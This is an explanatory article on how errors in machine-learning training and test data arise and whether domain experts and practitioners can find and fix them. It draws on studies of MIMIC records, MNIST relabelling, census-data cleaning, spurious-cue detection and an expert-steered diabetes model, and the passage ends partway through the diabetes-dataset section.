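# Can domain experts find and fix the data errors that make machine-learning models worse?

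## Data errors, the people who check them, and when a correction helps

In supervised machine learning, a computer program called a model learns to predict answers from examples. Each example pairs inputs, such as an X-ray image or a row of blood results, with a label, the recorded answer, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions match the labels in the training data as closely as possible. The developers then run the model on test data, separate examples not used in training, and count how often its predictions match the labels. Errors in the training data can cause the model to learn false patterns, and errors in the test data make the measure of its accuracy wrong. Researchers have begun to test whether people who know the subject, such as nurses or radiologists, can find these errors, and whether their corrections improve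 the model.

Test examples have to be separate from training examples because a model can memorise. In *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies for Multimodal Chest X-Ray*, Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026) re-examined 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients in MIMIC, a public collection of patient records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Their initial run had divided the set by image instead of by patient, so 77% of the test images belonged to people whose other images had already been used to develop the models. They scored the models by F2, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to catching true cases than to avoiding false alarms. Models that used only the patients' record data scored 0.930 on patients included in development and 0.322 on new patients, slightly below the 0.335 they would have scored by answering "yes" for every new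 patient.

### Three kinds of error in one hospital's records

A label error is an example whose recorded answer is wrong. Bui and colleagues traced the labels of those X-rays to a keyword search through the titles of diagnosis codes. Patients were labelled as having a fracture if a title contained "fracture", and the most frequent match was "age-related osteoporosis without current pathological fracture". Of the patients labelled positive for tuberculosis, 11.1% had a tuberculosis diagnosis; the rest had codes for a skin-test reaction or a past illness. The "lung cancer" rule accepted a malignant tumour anywhere in the body. Each patient's labels also came from a single admission but were applied to all of that patient's images. Matching each image to its own admission changed at least one label on 36.8% of the images. A clinician reading the matched titles would see what had gone wrong,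 but a programmer looking at a column of ones and zeros probably wouldn't.

A measurement error is a wrong input value. *Development of an Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict Endotracheal Intubation* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used MIMIC data to predict which intensive-care patients would soon need a breathing tube. The data included blood pH values as high as 999,999 (healthy blood is close to 7.4). The researchers counted 53 erroneous entries for pH, 58 for carbon dioxide, 59 for oxygen and 27 for bicarbonate, a negligible share of the total, and treated them all as missing.

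Values that absurd are easy to catch, but plausible errors are harder. In *JENGA*, Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann describe how an engineer's code filled in missing ages with zero, so the model treated those people as toddlers. They also found that the damage depends heavily on which column contains the error. When they deleted values from census-style records used to predict income, missing values for marital status hurt the predictions most, while missing values for type of employer hardly mattered. So a reviewer can correct a real error without improving the model.

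In a distribution problem, the data do not represent the cases the model will be used on, even though every record may be correct. Moon and colleagues tested their Boston-trained model at a hospital in Chuncheon, South Korea. The share of its alarms that were right fell from 51% to 14%, and the share of intubations it caught fell from 47% to 16%. But its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient who will need intubation above one who will not, rose from 0.888 to 0.913. The model could still rank patients by risk, but an alarm threshold tuned in Boston, where 25% of the patients went on a ventilator, fitted badly in Chuncheon, where 13% did. Moon and colleagues say hospitals would have to reset the threshold before using the model.

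Other measures do not always hold up so well. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, models trained at another hospital to predict death in intensive care lost 6.5 to 11.5 AUROC points (out of 100) when tested on MIMIC patients, and the losses in the opposite direction were similar. Outside checks often miss this because so many use data from the same hospital. The review *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* found that almost 80% of the studies that tested a model on outside data used a version of MIMIC.

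*A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) gives a finer classification, listing 35 types of error for data in tables and counting bias and outliers among the signs of error. The coarser division into three is practical because each kind needs a different repair: changing the answer, changing the input, or collecting other records.

### Random and systematic label noise

Researchers refer to label errors collectively as "label noise", and its pattern can matter as much as its amount. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the usual definitions of three types. Under symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of flipping to any other category. Under class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the true category, so that cats are mislabelled as dogs more often than as lorries. Under instance-dependent noise, it also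 depends on the individual example, and blurred or ambiguous examples are mislabelled more often than clear ones. Symmetric noise is random, but the other two types are systematic because they leave a pattern that a model can learn.

Random label errors often do less harm than systematic ones because the right label can remain the most common among similar records. If 80 of 100 near-identical examples in a ten-category task are mislabeled at random, the wrong labels scatter over nine categories, about nine in each, while 20 examples keep the right label. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, prove more generally that with c categories, an ideal classifier withstands uniform noise until the share of wrong labels passes (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten categories and 50% for two. If all the errors in a category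 go to one particular wrong category, the limit is 50% however many categories there are.

Both limits assume that errors are spread evenly across the examples in a category. If they are concentrated in one type of patient or image, wrong labels can outnumber correct ones there even when the overall error rate is low. In simulated data, Oyen and colleagues found that a neural network's accuracy dropped significantly with only 10% or 20% of labels wrong. They designed the errors to do the most harm by mislabelling the clearest cases, so the result is a worst case and is weak evidence about typical human error.

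In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) corrupted the labels of about 90,000 images of bowel tissue in nine categories, either at random or to mimic a trained network's mistakes. They then trained a standard model and measured its accuracy on clean test images.

| Label noise, and when in training accuracy was measured | 20% noise | 50% noise |
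|---|---|---|
| Random, at the best point | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| Image-dependent, at the best point | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Random, over the last rounds | 84.0% | 52.3% |
| Image-dependent, over the last rounds | 86.0% | 56.5% |

At 20% noise, random and systematic errors reduce performance by about the same amount. At 50%, systematic errors reduce it by 17 points more, provided that training stops early enough. If training continues too long, the model starts to memorise individual wrong labels, and random errors no longer do less harm than systematic ones.

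Whether random or biased labelling errors look more harmful also depends on how they are counted. Ding, Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Label Noise on the Learning Based Models*, used pulse recordings from intensive care that annotators had graded as good or bad. They flipped labels at random to imitate fatigue, or in one direction only to imitate a biased annotator. With 10,000 wrong labels in the training data, labelling bad recordings as good lowered accuracy by about nine points more than random flipping did. At a 50% flip rate, however, random flipping looked far worse, with one network reaching 73% accuracy, against 85% and 87% for the one-sided versions. But the one-sided rate applies to only one category, so it changes many fewer labels. Flipping half of all two-way labels at random also leaves them with no information, so 73% is hardly better than the 70% that answering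 "good" every time would have scored on the test recordings.

Errors in real datasets tend to follow patterns. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large collection of scanned documents, put the share of wrong labels at about 10.5% overall. The share was 31% for letters, mostly where letters were hard to tell from memos, and 4% for file folders. Hospital codes are worse. In *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* (Thomas-Rüddel, Rose and colleagues, 2025), trained physicians read 10,334 charts from ten German hospitals and found that only 30.7% of severe sepsis cases had the matching code. The patients without the code were less ill, averaging 2.6 failing organs against 4.0 for patients with it, and more of them had pneumonia. A model trained on those codes would learn to label milder sepsis as not sepsis. MIMIC has a similar weakness. *Experimental Evaluation and Development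 of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (2020) found signs that staff had left out some common diagnosis codes in up to 35% of cases.

### Who does the checking

A domain expert has training or experience in the subject the data describes, such as a nurse for blood pressure readings or a road inspector for photographs of potholes. Domain experts don't need to have trained a model. Data practitioners, such as data scientists and machine-learning engineers, know how to handle data and build models but often know little about the subject. Crowd workers label or check data online for a fee per task, usually without training in the subject. One person can belong to more than one group, and an expert in one subject, such as radiology, can be a layperson in another, such as tax records.

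*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a measurement, equal to the true answer plus error from three sources. The first is the difficulty of the item, which can lead any annotator to a wrong answer. The second is the annotator's stable tendencies, including ignorance. Someone without medical knowledge, for example, may reject a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures every time it comes up. The third is the passing lapse, as when a tired annotator mislabels an item they labeled correctly the day before. Subject knowledge mainly reduces the second kind of error. It does little about fatigue, and it cannot restore detail missing from a blurred image. For subjective questions, such as whether a post is hateful, Chew and colleagues allow that different people may have different true answers, so disagreement need not mean that anyone made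 a mistake.

Research papers often leave it unclear who their experts were. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 publications on building machine-learning systems, found by searching titles for phrases such as "domain expert" and "non-expert". In 51 of them, they found no explicit criteria for who counted as an expert. They tried to infer a definition from the study design, but could not for 29 papers. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. When papers did provide a basis for the term, it was usually a profession (31 papers) or a degree or certificate (30), and less often time spent doing the work (20). A title search does not give a representative sample of the field, but papers that mention expertise in their titles are where one would most expect a definition.

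"Experts corrected the data" could mean consultants with twenty years' practice or students who have taken one course, which makes results hard to compare. People with credentials can also lack the relevant knowledge. Díaz and Smith describe a study of Twitter posts in which members of the community concerned recognised references to gang disputes that graduate students of social work had missed, even after training. Nobody showed whether the difference changed a model's performance.

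In the review, experts took part in collecting or labelling data 44 times, but in deciding what the model should predict only four times. That is a narrow use of experts, because some errors arise earlier. The tuberculosis labels in the Boston X-rays, for example, went wrong when somebody chose a keyword, before there were any individual labels for an expert to check.

### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer goes through a dataset and flags the labels that look wrong. Sensitivity is the share of wrong labels that the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of correct labels that the reviewer leaves alone. Both measures are necessary because accuracy alone can be misleading. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a reviewer who flags nothing is still 95% accurate.

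Either figure requires knowing which records are actually wrong, so researchers need a reference label, the answer they agree to treat as correct. They often get it from several experts and settle disagreements by discussion or by bringing in a further expert, a process called adjudication. *Sepsis in silico* describes an 18-member committee that labelled 375 emergency-department visits. Two experts independently read the patient's full record, and a majority vote settled differences, with another expert joining if necessary. This takes a lot of labour, and the labels still depend on the experts' own ideas of what sepsis is.

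Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce. If they agree on a share A of the records, and chance alone would give a share E, then kappa = (A − E)/(1 − E). The adjustment for chance can be large. Two reviewers who each flag 5% of records at random will agree on about 90.5% of them, so if two reviewers who flag records at that rate agree on 93%, their kappa is only about 0.26. In the pulse-recording study, Ding and colleagues first gave five annotators the same 100 recordings and reported a high kappa of 0.87. But a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are correct, because an ambiguous image can mislead labellers in the same way.

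### When flipping a flagged label helps

A good reviewer can still make a dataset worse. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 binary labels, 500 are wrong. The reviewer flags 80% of the wrong labels (80% sensitivity) and 5% of the correct ones (95% specificity), and someone flips every flagged label.

The reviewer catches 80% of the 500 wrong labels, so flipping the flagged labels fixes 400 and leaves 100. The reviewer also flags 5% of the 9,500 correct labels, and flipping those introduces 475 new errors. The dataset now has 575 errors, up from 500.

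Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a small rate of false flags produces a great many of them. In general, with an error rate p, sensitivity s and specificity c, flipping helps only when

(1 − p)(1 − c) < p·s

The left side is the share of labels that flipping spoils, here 4.75%, and the right side is the share that it repairs, here 4%. The same reviewer would break even if 5.9% of the labels were initially wrong, or if specificity rose to 95.8%. On a cleaner dataset, the reviewer would need a higher specificity to break even.

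Now suppose that the reviewer sees only 1,000 suspicious records, which an algorithm has picked out, and that 400 of these are wrong.

| | Reviewer sees all 10,000 | Reviewer sees 1,000 suspicious records |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among those seen | 500 | 400 |
| Wrong labels fixed | 400 | 320 |
| Correct labels spoiled | 475 | 30 |
| Wrong labels missed or never seen | 100 | 180 |
| Errors at the end | 575 | 210 |

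The reviewer has not improved and fixes fewer errors than before, but the dataset ends with 210 errors instead of 575. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is as reliable on suspicious records as on ordinary ones, which is doubtful, since records often look suspicious because they are hard to judge. Even so, with 40% of the batch wrong and sensitivity still at 80%, specificity could fall to about 47% before flipping added more errors than it removed.

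Another solution is to add a second reviewer. If an equally good reviewer checks the 875 labels flagged in the full dataset, and only the labels that both reviewers flag are flipped, this fixes about 320 errors and introduces 24 new ones, leaving 204 in total. A second reviewer helps only to the extent that the two make independent mistakes, and both tend to misjudge hard items.

Another option is to delete the flagged records instead of flipping their labels. That leaves 9,125 records with 100 errors, or 1.1%, but also removes 475 good examples. Those may be the unusual cases the model needed to see, so deletion can reduce label errors but skew the distribution of the training data. With more than two categories, reviewers can't simply flip a label. They have to choose the right replacement, and can find an error but replace it with another.

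The number of errors also doesn't determine whether the model improves. If the original 500 errors all misrepresented one kind of patient, and the reviewer's 475 new ones were random, the model might improve even though the total went up. The model could also get worse with fewer errors, if a reviewer removed scattered mistakes but added consistent ones based on a misconception.

### Wrong labels in the test data

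Errors in the test data distort a model's score but don't change the model itself. If a model gives the right answer 95% of the time and 10% of the binary test labels are flipped at random, it gets credit when it and the label are both right (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%) or both wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%). Its score is then 86%, while a perfect model would score 90%.

Measured differences between models shrink as well. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 82% on the same labels, so a real gap of five points shows up as four. A half-point improvement, which is all that some corrections could be expected to bring, would also look smaller and would be hard to distinguish from chance variation in a small test set.

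Random errors in the test labels still leave the better model ahead on average, but systematic errors can reverse the order. Suppose the keyword rule that labelled "without current pathological fracture" as a fracture had produced both the training and the test labels, and had got 10% of them wrong. A model that had learned the mistake perfectly would score 100%, while one that classified every case correctly would score 90%. If clinicians corrected only the training labels, the measured accuracy would fall as the model improved.

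An experiment on correcting data therefore needs test labels that do not share the faults of the training labels. One of the collections that Ma and colleagues used meets this requirement. It contains 3,100 retinal photographs from community screening for diabetic eye disease, with community health workers' grades as the noisy labels and an expert consensus as the reference labels.

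## Experiments in which people look for known errors

Researchers can be certain which records are wrong if they write the records themselves or plant errors in clean data. For *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning*, AbdElazim, Islam and Milani (2026) built small tables from Canadian census data, with details such as education, occupation, income and region, and gave them to 51 participants to clean. Most participants had technical jobs. They could choose more than one role, and 18 chose data scientist, 14 software engineer and 12 data or business analyst. Cleaning took up a median of 44% of the time they spent on data.

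AbdElazim and colleagues planted records that looked odd but were valid. The results therefore show how often people raise false alarms, and thus their specificity, but not how many real errors they would miss.

### Five cleaning tasks with census records

For each task, the researchers defined which response would count as biased and assumed a rate at which careful people might still give it. They assumed 10% when the response was a plain mistake and 50% when people were choosing between two options that both seemed possible.

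| What participants did | Response counted as biased | How many gave it | Assumed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged suspicious records | Flagging at least one of two unusual but valid records | 31 of 51 | 10% |
| Reconsidered after seeing an expert's flags | Moving towards the expert | 31 of the 46 who changed an answer | 50% |
| Flagged suspicious records in a table with uneven formatting | Flagging at least one of two oddly formatted but valid records | 29 of 51 | 10% |
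| Filled in a missing education level, then saw software's suggestion | Moving towards the suggestion | 5 of 51 | 10% |
| Decided whether to fill in a missing income | Leaving it blank | 34 of 51 | 50% |
| Decided whether two records described one person | Merging them | 24 of 51 | 10% |

Every count except the one for the software's suggestion was significantly above its assumed rate.

The unusual records combined values that people don't expect together, such as a high income with no education after secondary school, or a woman working in construction. The 31 people who flagged one were also confident, with a median rating of 5, compared with 4 for all participants. Deleting or "correcting" these records would have introduced a distribution problem into a sound dataset.

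The false-alarm rate per record is less certain. The 51 participants each saw two unusual records, which gave 102 chances for a false alarm. Thirty-one people flagged one or both, so there were between 31 and 62 false alarms, a rate of 30% to 61%. In the earlier break-even calculation, a reviewer who flagged only 5% of the correct labels did more harm than good. But AbdElazim and colleagues chose these records to tempt people, and the rate for ordinary records is presumably much lower.

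The effect of the expert's flags is harder to interpret, because someone who knows less than an expert should often move towards the expert's view. To show that this does harm, the researchers would have to count how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong one. The figure of 31 out of 46 doesn't separate those cases from useful corrections.

People trusted software much less. They first chose an education level for a 35-year-old teacher, and then learned that an automated tool recommended "high school". Only five moved their answers towards it. Teachers usually need a degree, so this advice was easy to reject. People may accept plausible suggestions more readily, such as those from a language model.

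In some of the other tasks, the "biased" answer is defensible. One oddly formatted record listed the education level as "BACHELORS", and another listed an income as 61000 where neighbouring records used the form $93,000. The formatting does not change the meaning, but many programs treat "BACHELORS" and "Bachelors" as separate categories, so an engineer has good reason to flag the difference. That may be why participants who spent more time on cleaning were more likely to flag these records.

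AbdElazim and colleagues considered zero a reasonable value for a volunteer's missing income because volunteers aren't paid. But a volunteer may have a pension or a second job. Schelter and colleagues' example of code that turned missing ages into zeros shows the harm a bad guess can do. Leaving the field blank at least makes it clear that the value is unknown.

Twenty-four people merged two records with the names Li Wei and Wei Li. One was an HR manager earning $72,000 and the other a "People Operations Lead" earning $71,000. The researchers designed them as clearly different people. But Chinese names put the surname first and many Western forms put it last, so one person can appear under both versions, and the two job titles describe similar work. Participants who merged the records were about as confident as those who kept them apart (4.13 against 4.04 on average). With so little information,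 asking for a date of birth might have been the best answer.

The evidence about unusual records is therefore the strongest of the set, since a woman in construction isn't an error by any standard.

AbdElazim and colleagues also compared groups of participants. For each task they calculated how far the observed rate exceeded the assumed one, as a share of the greatest possible excess:

score = (observed rate − assumed rate) / (1 − assumed rate)

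The score across all participants for unusual records was (0.608 − 0.10)/0.90, or 56%. More senior participants scored higher on most measures. The researchers suggest that experience may make people more confident in their hunches. People in data-focused jobs did better than other technical staff on unusual records, merging and blanks, but moved towards the expert more often. Participants who usually worked with others merged the two names and left the income blank more often than those who worked alone.

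These comparisons are weak evidence because they split 51 people into small groups and use only one or two test items for each bias. The researchers call the group findings exploratory. The scores also depend heavily on the assumed rates. Two-thirds of participants left the income blank, which gives a score of 33% because the researchers assumed that half would. If they had assumed 10%, the score would be 63%.

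All participants saw the same tables, so nobody knows how many would have flagged the oddly formatted records if the formatting had been normal. The researchers also didn't train a model on the cleaned data. Few of the participants are likely to have been domain experts. A labour economist, for example, would know what software engineers earn in each Canadian province, and might have left the unusual records alone. Still, the results don't support the idea that skill with data is enough to tell a rare case from a wrong one.

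### Correcting planted errors in handwritten digits

People do far better when they can see the evidence and software shows them where to look. In *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2018) planted errors in MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. They changed 3,330 labels (4.8%). Almost all of these errors were systematic: 1,400 nines became sixes, 700 ones became fours, 700 threes became ones, 350 eights became twos and 175 sevens became threes. The other five were isolated mistakes. They also added five duplicate images.

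They then trained a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, on the faulty labels and compared its predictions with those labels. Most nines still had the right label, so the classifier learned what a nine looks like and predicted "nine" for many of the nines labeled "six". Its predictions differed from the labels for 5.63% of the images, or about 4,000, and participants saw only these. The screen grouped them by label and prediction, with the largest groups first. Participants could open a group, see similar images close together, select any number of them and change their labels all at once.

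The ten participants, recruited at a university, had a ten-minute introduction and then 15 minutes to work. Only two had any experience with neural networks. On average, they changed 2,902 labels, 27.5 of them wrongly, and cut the number of wrong labels from 3,330 to 477, a fall of about 86%. Everyone removed all the duplicates. Some of the apparently wrong changes were correct, because the participants had found mistakes in the original MNIST labels.

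Participants changed more than three labels a second, so they can't have judged each image separately. They saw that a group of nines had the label "six" and relabeled the whole group at once. This skill is useful because real errors often follow patterns, but the experiment is weak evidence about whether people can find scattered errors.

The short list also gave participants fewer chances to change correct labels by mistake. They corrected nearly 2,900 of the roughly 3,940 labels on it, so at least 73% of the listed labels were wrong and only about 600 to 1,100 were right. The 27.5 wrong changes are therefore 3% to 5% of the correct labels that people saw. At that rate, reviewing all 66,670 correct labels would have added roughly 1,700 to 3,000 errors. The real number would probably have been lower, because images that confuse a classifier tend to be harder for people too.

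Bäuerle and colleagues retrained the classifier on the labels each participant had corrected in 15 minutes, and average accuracy rose from 94.37% to 99.05%. Much of this gain may come from the scoring, because the labels used to measure accuracy were corrected too. A perfect model would have scored only 95.2% against labels that included the planted errors, so the original classifier was already within a percentage point of the maximum. After the corrections, the maximum was about 99.3%. The retrained classifier may well have been better, but there is no score on separate test images with clean labels to show by how much.

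The method depends on a good classifier. Bäuerle and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, using a simple classifier that was only 77% accurate. They found a frog labelled "cat", but a user would have had to inspect nearly 23% of the images, including many correctly labelled images that the classifier had got wrong. The images that specialists have to check are often hard for classifiers to label, so a specialist would have more images to inspect, and a smaller share of them would contain real errors.

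Anyone who can read is a domain expert in handwritten digits and can usually tell from the image whether its label is right. An unusual income in a census table is harder to judge, because the table contains nothing to check it against. This difference in evidence may matter more than any difference between the two groups of participants.

### Describing the cases a model gets wrong

Distribution problems are harder to score than wrong labels because no single record is at fault. One approach is to look for a subgroup of cases where the model does badly, such as stop signs in snow, because the training data may lack such cases. A developer who finds a subgroup can collect more examples of it, but will collect the wrong ones if they have described the subgroup incorrectly.

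In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could correctly describe subgroups of data on which a model performs poorly. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs. They used two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of similar-looking photographs on which the model made many mistakes. For comparison, they also made groups by picking the model's mistakes at random.

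The participants were 15 computer science students with some training or work experience in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and described the kind of image the model seemed to fail on. All three students who saw one of the groups wrote that the model struggled with broccoli on pizza.

The researchers then searched for other photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough matching photographs to test 136 of the 180 descriptions.

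| How the photographs were chosen | Share of descriptions that proved correct |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All groups | 51% (70 of 136) |

Only Domino was clearly better than random mistakes; the difference for PlaneSpot could have been chance. The results also omit 44 descriptions that the researchers couldn't test. This matters because a subgroup with few matching photographs may be the kind that the training data lacks.

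Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct. With Domino and PlaneSpot, students said their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs in a typical group. When at least 15 fitted, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for the two programs overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because the programs look for mistakes, so they can, for example, pick out the photographs of broccoli on pizza that the model got wrong and leave out those it got right. A person who sees only the failures can't tell whether the model usually fails on such images.

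The three students also often disagreed with each other. They all gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, and gave three different descriptions for 30%. Lack of subject knowledge is unlikely to explain this, because the images showed ordinary objects. Domain experts could have the same trouble, though they might think of better explanations. A quick test on further images would catch many wrong descriptions before anyone spent money on new data. Nobody in this experiment collected new data or retrained the model, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether a correct description leads to a better model.

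Johnson and colleagues told participants that there was a weakness to find, whereas *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) examined whether practitioners would look for one unprompted. The researchers interviewed 18 people with at least three years' experience as data scientists, data engineers or software engineers, and asked them to decide whether a model was ready for use. The model was meant to help blind people by recognising rooms in their homes. An intern had trained it on photographs from the web, many of them bright and professional, but users would take their own pictures at home. The researchers had also planted misleading patterns in the example images, such as a television in every living room and in no other type of room.

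Only two of the 18 participants worried that natural differences between the training photographs and the users' pictures might hurt the model. Some practitioners weren't concerned about a mismatch because they said they would aim for representative data anyway. Among participants with moderate or high experience of computer vision, three-quarters discussed searching for hidden failures only when the interviewer prompted them. The experts tended to start with the model's design and training settings, and one said, "Looking at the images is the last step."

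The interview was about a hypothetical model, and people might be more careful with a real one. But Balayn and colleagues had included the mismatch in the task description. Someone who works with blind users would probably think early on about dark rooms and badly aimed cameras, which is a reason to involve domain experts before anyone has found a fault.

### Noticing that a model relies on a misleading cue

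The television in every living room is a misleading cue, a detail that appears with the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. A model that uses such a cue can score well on test data with the same pattern but fail on other data. Researchers have hoped that explanations, which show what influenced a model's prediction, would help people notice these cues. A common type is a heat map that marks the most influential parts of an image.

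In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sold animal-recognition software. They saw pictures of dogs, along with a model's predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. Some models were sound, some had learned from images with misleading backgrounds, and others from wrong labels.

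Depending on the type of heat map, the median rating was 3 or 4 for the sound model, 2 or 3 for the model trained on misleading backgrounds, and 1 or 2 for the model trained on wrong labels. People rejected the model trained on wrong labels most firmly, mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong. In a separate test with 10% of the training labels flipped, an image's heat map looked much the same whether its label had been right or wrong.

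The heat maps were more informative about backgrounds. When the researchers put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, the heat maps highlighted the scenery. Most testers who saw a model with this kind of fault said that the heat map hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some of them still recommended the model.

These testers had at least seen pictures that contained the cue. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when people don't know what to look for. They recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and again asked for ratings of models that recognised dog breeds. They warned one group about possible misleading cues but not the other. Some participants saw only predictions, and others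 also saw one of three kinds of explanation: heat maps, the training examples that most influenced a prediction, or concept scores. A concept score measures how strongly a prediction depends on an idea, such as "striped pattern", that someone has defined with sample images.

| Median rating (1–5) | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
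|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

When participants had no warning, explanations made them doubt the faulty model but not reject it, lowering its rating from 4 to 3. Influential training examples lowered the sound model's rating just as much. Participants who had a warning but saw only predictions rated the faulty model above the sound one. They rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and concept scores.

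Somebody has to think of the cue and collect sample images of it before the software can produce a concept score. The scores can therefore confirm that a suspected cue matters, but they rarely help people discover cues they hadn't thought of.

In related tests without participants, the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children in one age group, so that a model learned to use the tag to estimate bone age. Heat maps highlighted the tag if it was in the image, but they did poorly when the cue was a blurred background. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that didn't rely on it, which could lead a reviewer to report a fault that wasn't there.

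*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It presents a method for comparing explanations and argues that some may reveal unknown cues. But people can fail to use the necessary information even when an explanation contains it, as did the testers who recommended a model that relied on the scenery.

Adebayo and colleagues point out that deciding whether a cue is misleading takes domain expertise. A radiologist, for example, knows that a hospital tag is not evidence about a child's bones. But such knowledge gave little protection against misleading cues in an experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, which Jabbour, Sjoding and Wiens led. The clinicians read real cases of respiratory failure along with a model's assessment,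 and half also saw an explanation of the assessment. The researchers deliberately biased some models, and the explanations for these highlighted irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, the biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, or by about nine when they came with explanations. An ordinary model with explanations raised accuracy by more than four points. The result shows that experts can look at a display of a misleading cue in their own field and still follow the model. The clinicians' task was to diagnose patients, so the experiment didn't measure how well they would audit the model if asked to.

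In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) showed people the training data itself. They ran three online experiments with a total of 769 participants, using a prototype system for recognising emotions in faces. In one set of training images, the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black. Another set contained only white faces. Every label could be correct, but a model trained on the first set might learn to use race as a sign of emotion, and a model trained on the second might do badly on faces that weren't white.

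Most participants noticed no bias. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, they generally became suspicious only when the system made more mistakes on Black people's faces. In the third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, Black participants were more likely to see a problem, especially when all the unhappy faces were Black. Choosing reviewers by job title would not identify people with this relevant knowledge. The researchers asked whether the system treated racial groups equally, so some participants may have noticed the racial pattern in the training data without expecting it to affect the system. People who know how models learn might have done better.

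Good labels can make this kind of problem harder to see. In another experiment, a Penn State team found that people who saw well-labelled images considered the training data more credible and trusted the system more. A reviewer who finds no errors in a sample of labels may conclude that the dataset is sound, even though correct labels don't show who is missing from it.

People struggle to think of the cue, so some researchers now have software propose candidates. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for models that classify text. Suppose that exclamation marks are common in positive film reviews. The software counts how often the model wrongly classifies negative reviews with exclamation marks as positive. If this happens significantly more often than for negative reviews without them, the software tests the cue further by altering the text.

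Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) do something similar for sound in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*. Their software cuts out the parts of a recording that most influenced the model, uses language models to describe them, and lists the ideas that recur in the descriptions. In tests on data with and without planted cues, it reliably found the cues that models relied on, including laughter used to predict applause.

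With a list like this, people don't have to guess the cue in advance, which was the main obstacle for the participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. But somebody who knows the model's intended use still has to judge each item, because software can't determine from the training data alone whether a cue is appropriate. For example, laughter may be a fair clue to applause if the model will be used on recordings of comedy shows, but a poor one for classical concerts.

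## Health workers and road inspectors changing a model's training data

Most participants in the experiments with planted errors were not experts in the subject of the data, and few of their corrections were used to train a model. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium instead gave health workers control over the training data of a model that predicts diabetes, and their software retrained the model whenever someone saved a change. *An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes the software, which the researchers tried out with 174 health workers in three studies.

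### A diabetes dataset with impossible zeros

For the first two studies, reported in *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) chose a public dataset because it was faulty. It contains the records of 768 Native American women over 21 from the Pima people. Each record has eight inputs: blood glucose, blood pressure, body mass index (BMI), insulin, skinfold thickness, age, number of pregnancies and a score for family history. The label indicates whether the woman had diabetes.

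Many of the inputs are zero. Zero is a normal number of pregnancies but an impossible blood pressure, so a reviewer has to know what each column means. The impossible zeros are measurement errors and probably stand for tests that nobody carried out. Some columns are also skewed, with most values bunched together and a few far away. The data include many more women without diabetes than with it. This may not be an error, since most women at a clinic don't have diabetes. But a model trained on few diabetic patients may learn to recognise them poorly.

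Participants could change the data in two ways. On the manual screen, they could drop a variable or use sliders to set its lowest and highest allowed values. In one example, a user narrows the range for blood pressure from 0–122 to 27.8–106, which removes the impossible zeros and some very high readings. On the automatic screen, they could read about problems such as outliers, duplicates and class imbalance, and tick the ones they wanted the software to correct. To correct class imbalance, the software adds artificial patients to the smaller category by blending the records of similar real patients.

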